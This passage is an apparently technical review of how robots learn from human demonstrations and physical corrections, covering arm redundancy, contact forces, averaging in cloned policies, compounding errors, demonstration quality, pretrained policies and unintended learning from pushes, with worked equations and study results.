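Chernova and Thomaz rule out kinesthetic teaching for people physically unable to do it. Many others can move the arm, but not along every path they would like. *Towards an intuitive industrial teaching interface for collaborative robots* (Dall'Alba and Boriero, 2025) compared hand guidance with a video-game controller in a study of 20 people with varied physical characteristics. The controller minimised the influence of those characteristics on the demonstrations, which suggests that people's bodies affect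 the movements they guide by hand.

### Where the elbow goes

It takes six numbers to describe where a gripper is and which way it points, three for position and three for orientation. An arm with seven joints therefore has one more than it needs. If J(q) is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the gripper's speed and rate of turn, there is always some joint motion for which

J(q)·q̇ = 0, with q̇ not zero

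In this motion the elbow swings while the gripper stays still. In an idealised arm with two 40 cm links and its wrist 60 cm from its shoulder, the elbow can move around a circle of radius √(40² − 30²), or about 26 cm. Two people could hold the cup in the same place with the robot's elbow in positions half a metre apart.

A person watching the cup may leave the robot's elbow wherever it ends up, or may raise it on purpose to clear the laptop's open screen. The joint angles look the same in both cases. If elbow height is among the robot's features, inverse reinforcement learning may give it a weight the teacher never intended.

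Combining demonstrations can make this worse. Suppose a simpler arm, again with two 40 cm links, moves only in a flat plane. One teacher bends the elbow 90 degrees to the left and another bends it 90 degrees to the right, and both put the hand at the target, 57 cm straight ahead of the shoulder. Averaging their joint angles gives a straight arm, which puts the hand 80 cm from the shoulder, 23 cm past the target.

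Engineers can avoid this by training on the gripper's position and orientation and having software calculate the joint angles. Kim and colleagues did this with their six-joint arm, which has no spare joint. On a seven-joint arm, this would discard the deliberate elbow positions along with the accidental ones, and the software would have to determine how to keep the elbow away from the screen. That would bring back part of the embodiment mapping that guidance was meant to remove.

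The elbow's position can also cause problems within a single demonstration. *How Should We Teach Robots?* notes that guidance requires people to keep track of the whole arm as well as the gripper. Someone can finish one movement with the arm in a position that makes the next movement awkward or hard to replay. This problem mattered most in tasks with contact or restricted motion, such as wrapping a cable around a fixture.

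### Hand forces and contact forces

When the gripper touches something, the equation of motion gains another term:

M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇)·q̇ + g(q) = τ_motor + τ_hand + τ_contact

Suppose the person uses the gripper to press a lid onto the coffee cup with 10 newtons and holds it there. Because the arm is still and the motors cancel gravity, the torques from the person's push and the lid's resistance cancel at every joint (τ_hand + τ_contact = 0). The joint torque sensors therefore give the same readings as if the gripper were resting against the lid without pressing. Once the arm moves, the readings combine contact forces with the force the person needs to drag the arm.

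*Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a survey of robot learning with force, lists as an advantage that guidance records forces from both the person and the environment, because the forces act through the robot's real body. This makes the contact realistic, but the robot will later have to produce the contact force without the person's hand, so the two forces must be separated. A sensor at the robot's fingertips can measure the contact force separately. One project in the survey used guidance to teach a robot to insert capacitors into a circuit board and measured the forces with a touch sensor.

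If the robot learns only from positions, it may learn to touch the lid without pressing it. An arm under impedance control behaves like a spring. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, its planned position has to be 2 cm beyond the lid's surface to press with 10 newtons, but the recorded path ends at the surface. If the robot treats all the recorded force as part of the task, it may learn to repeat the sideways push the teacher used to move the arm.

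### What the camera sees

Many current policies work from camera images, and for these the record mapping is not trivial. The teacher sees the table from where they are standing, while the robot's camera records it from somewhere else. Kim and colleagues explain that when a person moves the robot directly, their hands often block the camera's view of where the gripper meets the object. Research teams then have to replay each movement without the person or use software to fill in the hidden parts of the images.

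Having the teacher's arm visible in the camera image may harm learning as much as having the cup hidden from view. The teacher's forearm is pushing the robot, so its position in the image strongly predicts where the robot will move next. A cloned policy could learn to rely on the forearm, which will be missing when the robot works alone.

Kim and colleagues reduced these problems by mounting the camera on the robot's wrist and the handle on the back of its hand. They also showed the camera's picture on a nearby monitor so the teacher could see what the robot was recording. But a wrist camera captures less of the surrounding table, and might not show the laptop until the cup was already close to it.

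### Speed

The time a guided movement takes depends partly on how heavy the arm feels. If a person pushes with a steady force F for the first half of a straight movement and brakes with the same force for the second half, the movement takes

t = 2·√(m·d / F)

where d is the distance and m the mass the person feels at the handle. Moving 60 cm with a force of 10 newtons takes about 0.8 seconds if the arm feels like 2.5 kg, and about 1.5 seconds if it feels like 10 kg. The coffee is the same in both cases.

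People also have good reason to carry a full cup slowly, so the robot can't easily distinguish caution from the effort of moving its arm. An engineer could correct a uniformly slow demonstration by playing it back faster. But a heavy arm is hardest to manage when it changes direction, so people are likely to slow down most at the corners. If the path bends around the laptop, the robot may learn to slow down near laptops.

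### Guidance compared with other methods

Praveena and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that holding the robot changes how people move. They asked 24 novices aged 21 to 27 to stack foam and Lego blocks in four ways: with a gloved hand, by physically guiding a robot arm, by steering the same arm with a tracked controller, and with tongs that carry force sensors and motion-capture markers. The tongs limit people to a simple pinch, much as a robot's gripper would.

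Participants placed the blocks more accurately with their hand or the tongs than with either robot method. They also finished faster, moved a shorter distance and moved more smoothly, and all these differences were significant. Since the same people did the same tasks each way, much of the extra distance and jerkiness in the guided demonstrations must come from the method. Some of it may reflect how the researchers measured movement, because they tracked the back of the hand in one condition and the robot's gripper in another. A person who turns a block over with their fingers barely moves the back of their hand.

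The tongs don't avoid the correspondence problem, because software still has to find arm movements that carry the gripper along the recorded path. They make the demonstration more natural, but make it harder to translate the person's movements to the robot's body. This tradeoff is good when the arm can easily follow the path, but worse in a cluttered space, where the person doesn't see what the robot's elbow would hit.

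Comparisons with remote control give mixed results. Smith and Kennedy (2024), in *Towards Accessible Robot Control*, treat direct guidance as a standard that remote-control interfaces have yet to match, especially for inexperienced users. But in Dall'Alba and Boriero's study of assembly tasks, a game controller produced shorter paths, fewer waypoints and lower contact forces than guidance, although programming with the controller took longer.

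In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, eight people taught a seven-joint Franka Panda robot by physically guiding it, using a joystick, and making hand gestures. Five of them had never guided a robot arm before. The tasks were to pick up a peg and drop it into a bowl, touch a measurement point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. Each task had two or three versions, giving 168 demonstrations. The researchers then had the robot replay nearly all of the demonstrations at least three times each, and counted the roughly 4% that were unsafe to replay as failures.

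| Task | Guidance | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 88.0% success, 17.4 s | 99.2% success, 26.1 s | 92.7% success, 38.2 s |
| Probe | 83.0% success, 19.5 s | 80.3% success, 39.2 s | 72.2% success, 41.6 s |
| Cable | 58.1% success, 24.0 s | 53.1% success, 65.3 s | 48.8% success, 74.8 s |

The times are the average lengths of the demonstrations. Guidance was the fastest method in every task, and all the participants found it the easiest. They rated its mental demand at 1.71 out of 7, compared with 3.86 for the joystick.

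The differences in replay success are less convincing because each method had only 16 demonstrations of the peg and cable tasks and 24 of the probe task. Guidance's lead over the joystick is less than one demonstration in each of the probe and cable tasks, and the joystick's lead in the peg task is about two. The peg task mostly required moving the gripper down from above, with little turning of the wrist. The joystick may have helped because it keeps the gripper's angle fixed until the person deliberately changes it, whereas someone holding the arm can tilt the gripper by accident.

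If guidance left nothing to translate, a replay should succeed whenever the original demonstration did. Some replays failed because the demonstrations were already incomplete, such as those with too few loops of cable, but others failed because grasps slipped or probes were slightly misaligned. Replay also tests only whether the recorded movement works again in the same arrangement, not whether a robot could learn from it what to do in a new one. A demonstration that took the coffee on a pointless detour or carried it right beside the laptop would pass.

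Guidance had a much larger advantage over smartphone and camera tracking in Kim and colleagues' study, where it accounted for 481 of the 660 successful demonstrations. Participants had one minute to practise each task and two or three minutes to repeat it as often as they could. The tasks included pulling out a Jenga block, wiping a whiteboard and typing on a keyboard. With camera tracking, nobody managed to wipe the board or type the letters correctly, partly because people struggled to judge depth and the robot responded late. Guidance avoids both problems, but it also lets people feel contact through the handle, and the study doesn't separate these effects. Guidance also covered only the arm. In all three conditions, software translated the person's finger movements into the robot's, so the fingers still had an ordinary correspondence problem.

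The cube-moving policy learned from 200 demonstrations that a single operator recorded separately from the ten-person user study. Its success shows that guided demonstrations can train a good policy, but not how well a policy would work if it learned from people who had held the arm for only a few minutes.

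## How do flawed demonstrations become flawed policies?

A cloned policy learns a teacher's mistakes along with everything else in the demonstrations. How much harm a mistake does depends on the kind of policy, what the robot can observe, and what the other demonstrations contain.

### Averaging

Suppose a laptop 30 cm wide sits in the middle of the table, and everyone who teaches the robot keeps the cup 10 cm clear of its edge. Half of them pass on the left, 25 cm from the laptop's centre, and half pass on the right. A simple policy outputs one movement for each situation, and engineers often train it by minimising the squared difference between that movement and the recorded ones. If a is the sideways position the policy aims for, the average squared error is

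½(a + 25)² + ½(a − 25)² = a² + 625

This is smallest at a = 0, the centre of the laptop, so the policy that best fits the demonstrations aims straight at the laptop, even though every teacher avoided it.

An uneven split causes a less obvious problem. If nine teachers in ten pass on the left and the tenth passes on the right, the best single answer is 20 cm left of centre. The tenth teacher did nothing wrong, but including that demonstration cuts the clearance at the edge from 10 cm to 5 cm.

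Generative policies avoid this by producing a sample instead of an average. One kind, flow matching, mixes a recorded movement a with random noise z during training:

x_t = (1 − t)·z + t·a

A network learns to predict the direction a − z from the mixture, the value of t and the robot's observations. When the robot is working, the policy starts from fresh noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted directions until t = 1. The network still minimises squared error, so at first, when the mixture is nearly all noise, it predicts an average of left and right. But a mixture that has drifted left probably came from a left-hand demonstration, so the average soon includes almost only left-hand paths. Depending on the starting noise, the policy ends up going left or right, and rarely down the middle. Diffusion policies get a similar result by repeatedly removing noise from a random sequence of movements.

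A robot that learns every way people demonstrated a task can perform slightly worse than one that drops some of them. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that ordinary diffusion policies neglect some of the demonstrated ways and lose others completely. A modified training method preserved all four ways of placing a shoe, but success fell from 100% to 93%, mainly because of the ways it had restored.

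It is also unclear how much of the success of generative policies comes from avoiding averages. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) tested these policies on common benchmarks and attributed their advantage to computing each action in several steps, with training for the intermediate steps and some added randomness. A two-step policy trained by regression performed about as well as the flow-based ones. But those benchmarks may contain few situations where demonstrations split evenly between different actions, and a group of untrained teachers with different habits could easily produce such splits.

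Generative policies copy the mistakes in their demonstrations. If a cup tips in one demonstration out of five, a policy that matches the data perfectly will tip it in one run out of five. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that lower-quality demonstrations appeared to make diffusion policies worse at a task on a real robot.

### Hesitation

A person who stops for 3 seconds during a 12-second demonstration labels a quarter of the samples "do not move". At 30 samples a second, the demonstration then contains 90 samples of the arm staying in one position and perhaps one of it leaving.

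In that position, a policy without memory behaves differently depending on how it picks an action. If it picks the most common recorded action, it never moves again, because staying still leaves it in the same situation. If it averages them, it creeps forward at about a ninetieth of normal speed. If it samples from them, it has a 1 in 91 chance of leaving at each step, so it waits about 3 seconds on average but more than 9 seconds about 5% of the time. A policy with memory can do better because it can account for how long the arm has been still.

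Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested how a pause at the start of demonstrations affects a low-cost robot arm. One operator recorded demonstrations by remote control, putting a green ball in a basket. The recordings began with a median of 2.8 seconds in which nothing moved. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on them and counted the attempts in which the arm never started.

| Policy | Pretrained on other robot data | How far ahead it predicts | Never started |
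|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | No | 3.3 s | 0 of 300 |
| Diffusion Policy | No | 1.6 s | 106 of 110 |
| Diffusion Policy, opening pause removed | No | 1.6 s | 15 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | Yes | 1.7 s | 94 of 200 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 1.7 s | 0 of 310 |

Removing the pause also raised Diffusion Policy's successes from 3 of 110 attempts to 49 of 150. Cowling tested the two versions on different days, but a new policy trained with the pause left in and tested alongside the trimmed ones still failed to start in 9 out of 10 attempts.

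Cowling suggests that a policy freezes when the recorded pause is longer than the stretch of movement it predicts, since its training examples from the starting position then often contain no movement. This fits ACT, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA but not π0.5, which predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze. Copying the pauses can't fully explain the freezing either, because a policy that reproduced them exactly would start moving after about three seconds, and these arms stayed still for the full 30 seconds of the attempt. Lighting also contributed to the problem for Diffusion Policy. The tests took place in a dimmer room than the demonstrations, and brighter light raised the number of starts from 2 to 16 in 50 attempts.

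Someone who takes hold of a robot's arm and then thinks about where to move a cup will record a pause at the start of the demonstration. An engineer can safely cut that pause. A later pause beside a laptop is harder to deal with, because the person may have stopped there on purpose.

### Compounding errors

Even a policy that copies its demonstrations well makes small errors, and each one can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered. If a robot carrying a cup drifts 3 cm towards a laptop, and no teacher let it drift there, the policy has no example of how to bring the cup back. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too.

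Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it, for a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation,

J(teacher) − J(policy) ≲ min{H, εH²}

J is the total reward, with at most one point per step, and H is the number of steps. ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the teacher's in a given situation, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The square appears because an error at step t can lose all H − t remaining points, and summing ε(H − t) over all steps gives about εH²/2.

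A 12-second task with ten decisions a second has a horizon H of 120. With an error rate ε of 0.1%, the bound εH² is 14.4 points out of 120. If each error lost only one point, the expected loss would be 0.12. At an error rate of 1%, the bound is 144, which is more than the total available, so it no longer guarantees anything. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), the bound is tight, meaning that losses can grow this fast in the worst case.

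Like the guarantee for inverse reinforcement learning, Ross and Bagnell's bound only compares the robot with its teacher. It also doesn't apply directly to teachers who do different things in the same situation, as untrained teachers often do. A slightly clumsy demonstration may still be useful because it can include a recovery, such as when the teacher lets the cup drift and then brings it back, although the policy may copy the drift too.

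A method called DAgger deliberately collects recoveries. The partly trained policy acts, the teacher gives the right action for the situations it reaches, and the policy is trained again on all the data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proves guarantees for DAgger in the situations the policy creates. If a teacher who takes over after an error can limit the resulting loss to μ points, the H² in the bound becomes μH. With μ = 5, the 14.4 points in the coffee example fall to 0.6.

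Some mistakes, such as spilling coffee, can't be undone, so μ, the most that one mistake can add to the robot's total error, is sometimes as large as the length of the task. In the worst case, DAgger does no better than behavioral cloning. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) also note in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that switching control at random between the person and the robot feels unnatural and makes the person's control noisier.

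### Hidden cues

People also act on things the robot doesn't record. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, point out that a person's next action may depend on their previous actions or the device they are using, as well as on the current scene. A cloned policy has to predict the same action from its observations alone, so it relies on whatever in them happens to correlate with that action.

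For example, a teacher carries full cups slowly and half-full cups quickly, and the robot's camera can't see into the cup. The teacher gives 50 demonstrations with each. By chance, 45 of the full cups and 5 of the half-full cups have saucers. Since 45 of the 50 demonstrations with a saucer are slow, the policy learns to move slowly 90% of the time when there is a saucer and 10% of the time when there isn't. This is the best possible prediction from the robot's observations, so testing the policy on more recordings from the same sessions won't reveal a problem. When people stop using saucers, the robot will carry 90% of full cups quickly.

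More demonstrations help only if some show the saucer without a full cup, or a full cup without the saucer. Otherwise, they strengthen the policy's learned association between the two.

Large policies can also learn to ignore what their cameras show. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning OpenVLA, a pretrained policy that takes camera images and written instructions, for a UR5 robot arm. The policy soon reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but its actions depended little on the images. The researchers think it was probably relying on biases in the training data. They didn't trace those biases to anything a teacher knew, and they trained the policy without checking it on separate data, so it may have memorised the demonstrations.

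*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a report on a large robot policy from Physical Intelligence, gives a clearer example. The company's earlier policies struggled with instructions that went against the usual pattern in their data, such as putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. They had learned where dishes normally go and relied on this even when the instruction was different. The newer policy followed such instructions much better, though for one of the tasks it also needed generated pictures of the intended result.

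### Missing, redundant and wrong demonstrations

A policy can also fail because the teacher stops before demonstrating states that the robot can't yet handle. Sena and Howard attribute these undemonstrated states to teachers overestimating what the robot has learned. Ambiguous demonstrations usually occur when the teacher instead underestimates how much the robot learned from earlier demonstrations and repeats them.

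Sena and Howard base their measure of teaching efficiency on efficacy, the share of a task's situations that the robot handles correctly. An ambiguous demonstration barely changes efficacy, while they expect an unsuccessful one to lower it or leave it unchanged.

Efficacy alone can't identify the cause, because a good demonstration on the right of the laptop could also lower it by pulling an averaging policy towards the middle.

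In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning guided a small arm through a 20 by 30 cm maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, which the researchers tested at 140 points. Without feedback, median efficiency was 7.6%, and only seven people taught the robot reasonably well. Most of the others stopped too soon. When a display showed which starting points the robot could handle, efficiency rose to 13.4%, and a set of rules for choosing demonstrations brought it to 14%.

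The 180% improvement that Sena and Howard report is a ratio. 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, so the actual increase was closer to 80%. With this feedback, a teacher whose demonstrations each added 5 percentage points would add about 9 per demonstration, not the 14 that a 180% increase would give.

The second experiment took place at a horticultural site, where 36 workers taught a seven-joint arm to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions. Nine people taught under each of four conditions, in three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

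| Feedback while teaching | Mean efficiency | Wrong plant | Ambiguous demonstrations | Undemonstrated states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 4 | 54 | 499 |
| Robot repeats the last demonstration | 13.9% | 0 | 51 | 619 |
| Teacher chooses what to test | 15.3% | 3 | 39 | 485 |
| Robot tries five set positions | 23.5% | 3 | 6 | 827 |

People rarely demonstrated on the wrong plant. They wasted demonstrations or left parts of the tray uncovered much more often. Watching the robot repeat the last demonstration helped them notice when they had picked the wrong plant, but it didn't show them whether the robot could handle any other position.

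The most efficient group also left the most states undemonstrated. If the totals cover all 27 sessions in each group, its robots had gaps at about 31% of positions, compared with 18% for the group without feedback. Each test took about 25 seconds, so teachers who ran five after every demonstration had time for at most seven demonstrations. They may have run out of time or stopped too early. Either way, a robot can score well on efficiency but be less ready for work than one whose teacher gave more demonstrations.

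### When consistent data is too narrow

Having all teachers demonstrate a task the same way can reduce the averaging caused by their disagreement, but Belkhale and colleagues explain why this works only up to a point. They define a dataset's quality by how closely the situations a trained policy encounters match those the teacher encountered, so quality depends on the learning method as well as on the demonstrations.

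*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) compares three sets of demonstrations from novices who saw different displays while operating a robot remotely. With one learning method, demonstrations from those who saw the most prominent hand markers produced the worst policy, which succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 66% for a policy trained on another set. With a second learning method, the same demonstrations produced the best policy of the three.

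Belkhale and colleagues identify two properties that determine the quality of demonstrations. One is action divergence, the difference between what the policy does and what the teacher would do in the same situation. Pauses, shaky movements and competing strategies all tend to increase it because they make the teacher's actions harder to learn. In the bound they derive, divergence at step t has a weight of (H − t)/H, where H is the number of steps in the task and t starts at 0. In a 120-step task, the first step has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 1/120, so unsteady movements can do more damage early in the task than late.

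Transition diversity is how much the next situation varies after the same action. For example, the arm may get nudged or the cup may slip slightly in the gripper. The teacher then has to respond from a new position, so the recording covers more of the table even if the teacher acts consistently.

If fifty people carry the cup along exactly the same line, the policy can learn almost perfectly what to do on that line. But it has no data from a few centimetres away, where nothing limits how far its actions can differ from the right ones.

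Too much variety spreads the data thinly. For random disturbances of size σ, Belkhale and colleagues calculate the chance that the robot's next position is close to one in the data:

coverage = 1 − (1 − erf(r / 2σ)^d)^N

Here r is the threshold for counting as close enough, d is the number of dimensions, N is the number of recorded examples from the same situation, and erf is a standard function for bell-curve probabilities. In two dimensions, with r equal to σ, ten examples give 96% coverage. Doubling the size of the disturbances cuts this to 55%, and restoring 96% coverage takes about 40 examples.

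Simulations showed the same pattern. A scripted robot arm demonstrated putting a square nut on a peg while the researchers disturbed it at random. Up to a point, larger disturbances improved the cloned policies, then made them worse. When noise was added to the script's own actions instead, the arm covered the same positions but the policies were worse, especially with only 50 demonstrations. This suggests it's better to vary where the cup starts than how people handle it. But the added noise had no preferred direction, unlike a person who always pulls the cup towards their own body, so the experiment probably understates the harm a real teacher's habits can do.

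### Operators of differing skill

The 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues, known as robomimic, compared demonstrations from better, adequate and inexperienced operators. Each group had two people, who each gave 50 demonstrations per task by remotely controlling a simulated arm. The researchers trained one policy that used only the current observation and a recurrent one that also used earlier observations. The table gives success rates for the can-moving and square-nut tasks.

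| Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from better operators | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| 100 from adequate operators | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| 200 from better and inexperienced operators | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the better operators' made the policy without memory worse at both tasks, but it raised the success rate of the policy with memory on the nut task from 66% to 73%. This may be partly because the inexperienced operators were slow, and a policy with memory handles pauses better. Belkhale and colleagues report that the inexperienced operators' nut demonstrations averaged 350 steps, compared with 190 for the better operators.

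These percentages are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best version of each policy found during training. With only two operators in each group, some of the differences may also reflect individual habits rather than skill. Belkhale and colleagues saw the inexperienced operators grasp the nut in several different places, a variation that a simple score for step-by-step consistency did not capture.

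Mandlekar and colleagues also tried methods that use success or failure to work out which recorded actions are worth copying. These methods did badly, even though they should suit demonstrations of mixed quality. When trained on the inexperienced operators' demonstrations of the can task, the two standard methods succeeded only 29% and 4% of the time.

Later work made the resulting policy depend less on the operator's skill. *MimicGen* (2023) describes a system that automatically generates large datasets from a few human demonstrations. Policies trained on data generated from ten demonstrations by one of robomimic's inexperienced operators performed about as well as those based on a more skilled operator's demonstrations.

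### Do large pretrained policies cope better?

Many recent policies start as a model trained on images and text. Engineers train this model on thousands of demonstrations of many tasks, then fine-tune it on a small set of demonstrations of the task they need. Poor demonstrations can enter either set, but they seem to do less harm in the larger one.

In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) pretrained three policies on 5,000 demonstrations by people controlling a simulated robot, with their hesitations and detours left in. After fine-tuning on 24 new tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 57% of attempts, compared with 9% without this pretraining. Pretraining on 19,250 such demonstrations also raised its success rate on ten real-robot tasks from 10% to 32%. *EgoScale* (2026) similarly reports that large amounts of noisy human data improved average task completion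 by over 55% compared with training from scratch.

Yan and colleagues then added a quality score from 1 to 5 to each demonstration's instruction and prompted the trained policy with a score of 5. If poor demonstrations had been holding π0.5 back, this should have helped it a lot. Its success rose by an average of only 4% over three training runs, relative to training without the scores, with a standard deviation of 6%. SmolVLA gained 23%, but with a standard deviation of 45%. The scores, which the researchers computed from how steadily each demonstration progressed towards the goal, agreed only moderately with human judgements. The small gain for π0.5 could therefore mean that it tolerates poor demonstrations, or that the scores didn't identify them well.

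Ai and colleagues found a larger effect with human ratings. They trained versions of π0.7 to fold laundry using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of their demonstrations, or all of them. Adding lower-rated demonstrations could make the policy worse when they were unlabelled, whereas the policy kept improving when the training data included quality labels. Ai and colleagues attribute the decline to unlabelled training, which they say averages different strategies. Their model uses flow matching, which should prevent averaging within a single movement, but the policy could still start folding a shirt one person's way and continue another's.

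An untrained person teaching a robot at home or at work usually supplies the fine-tuning data. Developers are more careful at this stage than in pretraining. According to *Physical AI*, the makers of π0, an earlier model in the same series, pretrained it on varied data to teach it to recover from errors, then used carefully selected demonstrations to make it precise. Cowling's recordings with the opening pause were also used for fine-tuning, and SmolVLA froze in nearly half its attempts despite its pretraining.

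Pretraining helps more clearly when demonstrations are scarce. After 12 demonstrations, π0.5 put the ball in the basket in 16 of 40 attempts, while ACT, which had no robot pretraining, did so in 1. But π0.5's success depended on how Cowling fine-tuned it. With a common method that adjusts less than 0.1% of the model's weights, it succeeded in only 4 of 110 attempts across all dataset sizes, compared with 130 of 200 when Cowling retrained the entire part of the model that produces actions. The same operator recorded every demonstration, so the comparison can't show how π0.5 would have done with 12 demonstrations from someone who had never taught a robot.

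## How does a physical correction teach something the person did not intend?

A slip in a physical correction can change the robot's objective within the same movement, whereas a slip in a demonstration can affect the robot only after training. Someone who pushes the arm down to bring the coffee closer to the table may also tip the cup, and the robot may learn to give less weight to keeping the cup upright. Roboticists call this unintended learning, a change in the learned objective that the teacher didn't mean to cause. It arises in the calculation that turns a push into new weights.

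### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, start from the noisily rational model, in which the person tends to choose a push that leads to a high reward over the rest of the task, minus a penalty for their own effort. To use this model exactly, the robot would have to work out the best way to finish the task after every possible push, for every possible set of weights. It can't do that while someone is pushing its arm, so it approximates the model by keeping one best estimate of the weights, planning as if that estimate were correct, and comparing whole paths instead of individual forces.

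The robot first converts the push into a path the person might have wanted:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μ·A⁻¹·U

In this step, called trajectory deformation, ξ_r is the path the robot planned and ξ_h is the path it infers the person intended. U contains the turning forces that the push put on the joints at that moment, with zeros for every other moment, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the push bends the path smoothly. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues used, if a path has fixed ends and three points in between, a push that turns a joint by 8 degrees at the middle point also turns it by 4 degrees at the points on either side.

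Next, the robot compares the features of the two paths. If ΔΦ is the list of differences, Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r), the model becomes approximately

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The second term reflects people's reluctance to make large corrections. The robot also has some trust in its initial weights θ₀, which the method represents as a bell curve around them with variance α. After several pushes, the best estimate is the θ that maximises

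θ·(sum of all ΔΦ so far) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't depend on the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α·(sum of all ΔΦ so far), so each new correction changes the weights by

θ_new = θ_old + α·ΔΦ

The robot raises the weight of each feature that increases along the bent path and lowers the weight of each feature that decreases. It then replans with the new weights and repeats this process at every time step while the person keeps pushing.

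The constant α acts as a learning rate, and in the derivation it represents the robot's initial uncertainty about its weights. The derivation also implies that the path bends in proportion to the force, so a push that is twice as hard changes the weights roughly twice as much, whether or not the person was being careful.

### What happens when the person lets go

Under impedance control, a robot springs back when touched. Other controllers make it stop, go limp or slow down. All of these controllers treat the push as a disturbance and leave the robot's weights unchanged. Setting α to zero in the learning method reduces it to impedance control.

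A halfway option is for the robot to keep the bent path but learn nothing about why the person bent it. Losey and colleagues compared this option with learning from the corrections, using a simulated robot that had to keep coffee away from a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. The robot that only bent its path needed more, because each push fixed one stretch of the path and left the rest nearly unchanged.

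The first user study compared learning with impedance control on the three cup-carrying tasks described earlier (tilt, height and the laptop). Each movement took 15 seconds, and each of the ten participants did every task twice with each controller. Bajcsy and colleagues found that learning significantly reduced effort, time and task cost (p < 0.0001 for all three). They measured task cost as how far the relevant feature was from its value on the desired path. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the impedance-controlled robot 1.7. But they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes seem to "fall into another mode".

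All ten participants had technical backgrounds, so the study provides little evidence about non-experts. It also couldn't have revealed much unintended learning, because in each task the robot had only one weight to learn, the one the person was trying to correct. If a push also tipped the cup during the height task, the robot couldn't learn anything from the tipping.

### How a push reaches the wrong feature

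When the robot is learning several weights, a push can easily change more than one feature. This can happen because people's hands slip or because they tend to pull the arm towards themselves. Even a perfectly straight push can change more than one feature because of the arm's geometry.

Suppose a person pushes straight down on the hand of a simple robot arm with two 40 cm links. The elbow is raised and bent at 90 degrees, and the hand is level with the shoulder. The hand is 57 cm from the shoulder horizontally but only 28 cm from the elbow, so the push puts twice as much turning force on the shoulder. Trajectory deformation turns each joint in proportion to the turning force on it, which tips the hand forward. When the hand has dropped 5 cm, it has tipped about 6 degrees. To lower the cup without tipping it, the person has to twist the hand back while pushing down, and most people wouldn't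 know that.

Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0 to keeping the cup close to the table and 1 to keeping it upright, with α = 0.5. The person pushes the arm down, which raises table closeness by 0.6 but lowers uprightness by 0.3. The new weights are

(0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.6, −0.3) = (0.3, 0.85)

The robot has learned to carry the cup lower, as the person wanted, but it has also learned to give less weight to avoiding spills. The method doesn't distinguish between the two changes because it treats every effect of the push as intended.

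### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues call this rule "all-at-once" learning. They propose an alternative that assumes the person is trying to change only one feature at any moment, so the robot has to guess which one. It could calculate how adjusting each weight slightly would change its best path, then pick the weight whose effect most resembles the correction. But this is too slow to do during a push, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then picks the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight.

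In the example, table closeness changed most, so one-at-a-time learning gives (0.3, 1) and doesn't update uprightness. But the rule can pick the wrong feature. If the person pushes clumsily and the cup tips a lot, the features might change by (0.2, −0.5), and the rule would update uprightness instead.

| Change in closeness and uprightness | Weights after all-at-once | Weights after one-at-a-time |
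|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.3 | 0.3, 0.85 | 0.3, 1 |
| 0.2, −0.5 | 0.1, 0.75 | 0, 0.75 |

After the clumsy push, a robot that updates one weight per correction has changed only the weight on uprightness, which the person did not mean to change. A robot that updates all its weights at once makes the same mistake, but it also learns a little of what the person wanted.

Which feature "changed most" also depends on how the designer scales the features. Losey and colleagues scaled theirs to be equally sensitive. With an uprightness scale three times as sensitive, the first push would have registered as (0.6, −0.9), and the robot would have updated uprightness instead of closeness. But the robot guesses again at every time step, so a push that begins with a slip can still teach the right thing a moment later.

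The one-at-a-time rule worked as intended in simulations. A simulated person wanted the coffee closer to the table, but tended to pull it towards their own body while correcting the robot. The all-at-once robot wrongly learned that its distance from the person mattered. Over 100 runs, the simulated person had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two rules behaved identically.

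### The second user study

Losey and colleagues then tested the two rules with 12 people from the University of California, Berkeley, aged 18 to 30. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used this seven-joint arm before. The robot took a cup from the participant and put it on a table. The three features of its objective were the length of the path, the distance from the table and the angle of the cup.

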